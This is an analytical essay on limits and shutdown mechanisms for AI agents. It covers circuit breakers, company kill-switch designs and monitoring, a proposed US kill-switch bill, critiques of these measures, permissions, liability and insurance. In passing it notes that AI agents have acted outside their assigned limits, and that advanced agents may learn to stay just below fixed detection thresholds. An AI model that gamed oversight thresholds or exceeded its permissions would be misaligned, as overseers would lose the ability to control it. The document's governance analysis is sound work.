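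In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers with several levels. A sudden jump in transactions between agents might first trigger higher fees or slow the busiest agents, and in the worst case pause all but essential activity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues for similar limits because competition pushes firms to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them. Regulators could require pauses, make agents return to earlier strategies when their behavior crosses a threshold, or limit how often they update.

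None of these proposals has a track record like that of trading limits. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on such instability has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems. The proposals also fit marketplaces best, because a marketplace's designers can create most of the six conditions. They can choose the currency, register each agent's legal owner and send every transaction through one system. Nobody can create those conditions for a company's strategy decisions. The work is therefore good support for limits on purchasing agents but has little bearing on strategy.

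*Distributional AGI Safety* departs from stock market practice by proposing that some triggers be secret and change over time, because it predicts that advanced agents will learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. This makes sense for detecting fraud but would be a poor way to set a spending cap, because a purchasing agent has to know its budget to do its job.

*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), a Lawfare article, discusses only AI in trading, but one of its arguments applies more widely. Frazier considers a ban on trading algorithms "off the table" because the whole industry relies on them, and looks at milder measures instead. The economist Albert Kyle proposed one in which traders would state a quantity and a maximum speed, and the exchange would spread the trade over the day.

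Limits are the obvious choice once everyone relies on a technology, but the argument for them is weaker where companies don't yet depend on AI and can still refuse to delegate a decision. Most could decide not to let AI set their strategy, and banning AI from rejecting job applicants would disrupt business far less than banning automated trading.

*Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020) doubts that slowing AI systems down can work for long. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers to give panicking people time to think, but a lack of rational thought isn't usually the problem with algorithms. Delays may also remove what makes fast systems valuable, and Chesterman calls the approach "unsustainable" as computers keep getting faster.

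The point about panic is fair, but halts also give firms time to check their data. Delay is a strong objection when a decision's value depends on speed, but hiring and strategy gain little from decisions made in milliseconds. The objection also doesn't apply to every limit, because an automatic check can be very fast, and trading costs fell after brokers had to add credit checks.

Chesterman's own example of online pricing shows that a delay can sometimes be the remedy. Two sellers might use programs that instantly match each other's price cuts. Neither gains any customers by cutting, so prices stay high without any agreement. Each price is legal by itself, and a limit on single price changes wouldn't help. Chesterman cites a proposal to delay price changes, by 12 hours in some online marketplaces. The first seller to cut would then keep the extra customers for half a day, which could make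 cutting worthwhile again.

### Shutdown tools and their critics

AI companies are also building kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that advanced systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The companies described there use different approaches:

- At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior. They must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.
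- Anthropic concentrates on detection. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behavior, hold up risky actions and alert people.
- MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a tool that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can stop one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account.

AI agents have sometimes acted outside their assigned limits, so such tools have to work without the agent's cooperation.

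Under OpenAI's procedure, not knowing the cause of an alarm is a reason to stop, which avoids one of Knight's mistakes. Thirty minutes is still too long for the fastest accidents. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time.

In July 2026, two members of Congress proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that would require the largest AI developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used over $100 million of computing.

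Under the bill described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The damage trigger has the same flaw as the 2010 stock pauses, which took effect only after a bad trade had happened. The loss-of-control trigger could work earlier, but no index measures control, so officials would have to judge whether a company had lost it.

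Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. One that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the fine out of its revenue. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

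Kohlberg (2026), in *Dead Man's Switches Are the Wrong Metaphor for AI Governance*, disputes the assumption that an AI system is dangerous when it runs and safe when it is off. This is the most serious objection to the trading model, which depends on a pause being fairly safe. When a stock market halts, everyone stops together and the shares are still there afterwards. If a hospital relied on AI to schedule operations, patients would still need surgery after a shutdown. A kill switch for such a system needs a fallback that staff have practiced, just as a trading firm needs a plan for unfinished hedges.

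The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that compulsory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. An attacker who gained control of a switch could cut off every service that depended on the model. This danger is a better reason to guard switches closely and build them to stop one service at a time than to do without them.

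In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) has more faith in containment, or restricting in advance what a system can reach, than in kill switches. Securities firms use both approaches, in the form of pre-trade checks and kill switches.

### Limits where there is no price

Companies can limit an AI agent's scope even when they can't put a price on its decisions. They can restrict how many people it affects, which records it can change and how long its authority lasts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital permission that names the agent and the person who granted it. The permission expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it earlier. A shop could, for example, let an agent change the prices of 50 products until Friday.

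Staged release can work for some business decisions as well as for software. A retailer with 40 stores can try an agent's new pricing plan in two of them and compare their sales with the rest. It can't test a merger this way, because buying 5% of a competitor's factory wouldn't show how the full merger would go.

A waiting period gives people time to object to a decision before it takes effect. For example, an AI agent's decision to drop a supplier might take effect only after 30 days. The delay does little harm when nothing is urgent, but it helps only if someone examines the decision during that time, using some information that doesn't come from the agent.

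Liability makes the company that uses an agent pay after the agent causes harm. When several agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to tell which one was at fault, so *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating the group as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. Slow harm is a harder problem because it can be difficult to prove. If a hiring system does $10 million of harm but victims have only a 20% chance of proving it, the company expects to pay $2 million, and a company that thinks only of money would spend no more than that on prevention.

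*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests requiring an agent to deposit assets as a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent conduct. This avoids having to recover money from a bankrupt company, but the deposit has to stay in place until the harm would be visible, which might take a month for a purchase and could take ten years for a strategy.

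Insurers can put a price on some of these risks. If 1,000 companies use AI purchasing agents and ten of them lose $2 million each in a typical year, the average loss is $20,000 per company. An insurer could charge somewhat more than that and offer a discount for spending caps and a tested kill switch. The discount would give companies a reason to adopt these controls even where no law requires them.

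The calculation holds only if the losses are independent. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, as could happen when trading agents make correlated errors, the claims come to $2 billion against yearly premiums of little more than $20 million. Insurers would need to limit how many customers rely on one model, or charge more to cover the most popular models.

Insurance is least likely to help with strategic decisions. An insurer would have to separate the agent's mistakes from bad luck, which could take longer than most policies last. An insured company would also have less reason to question its agent's plans.
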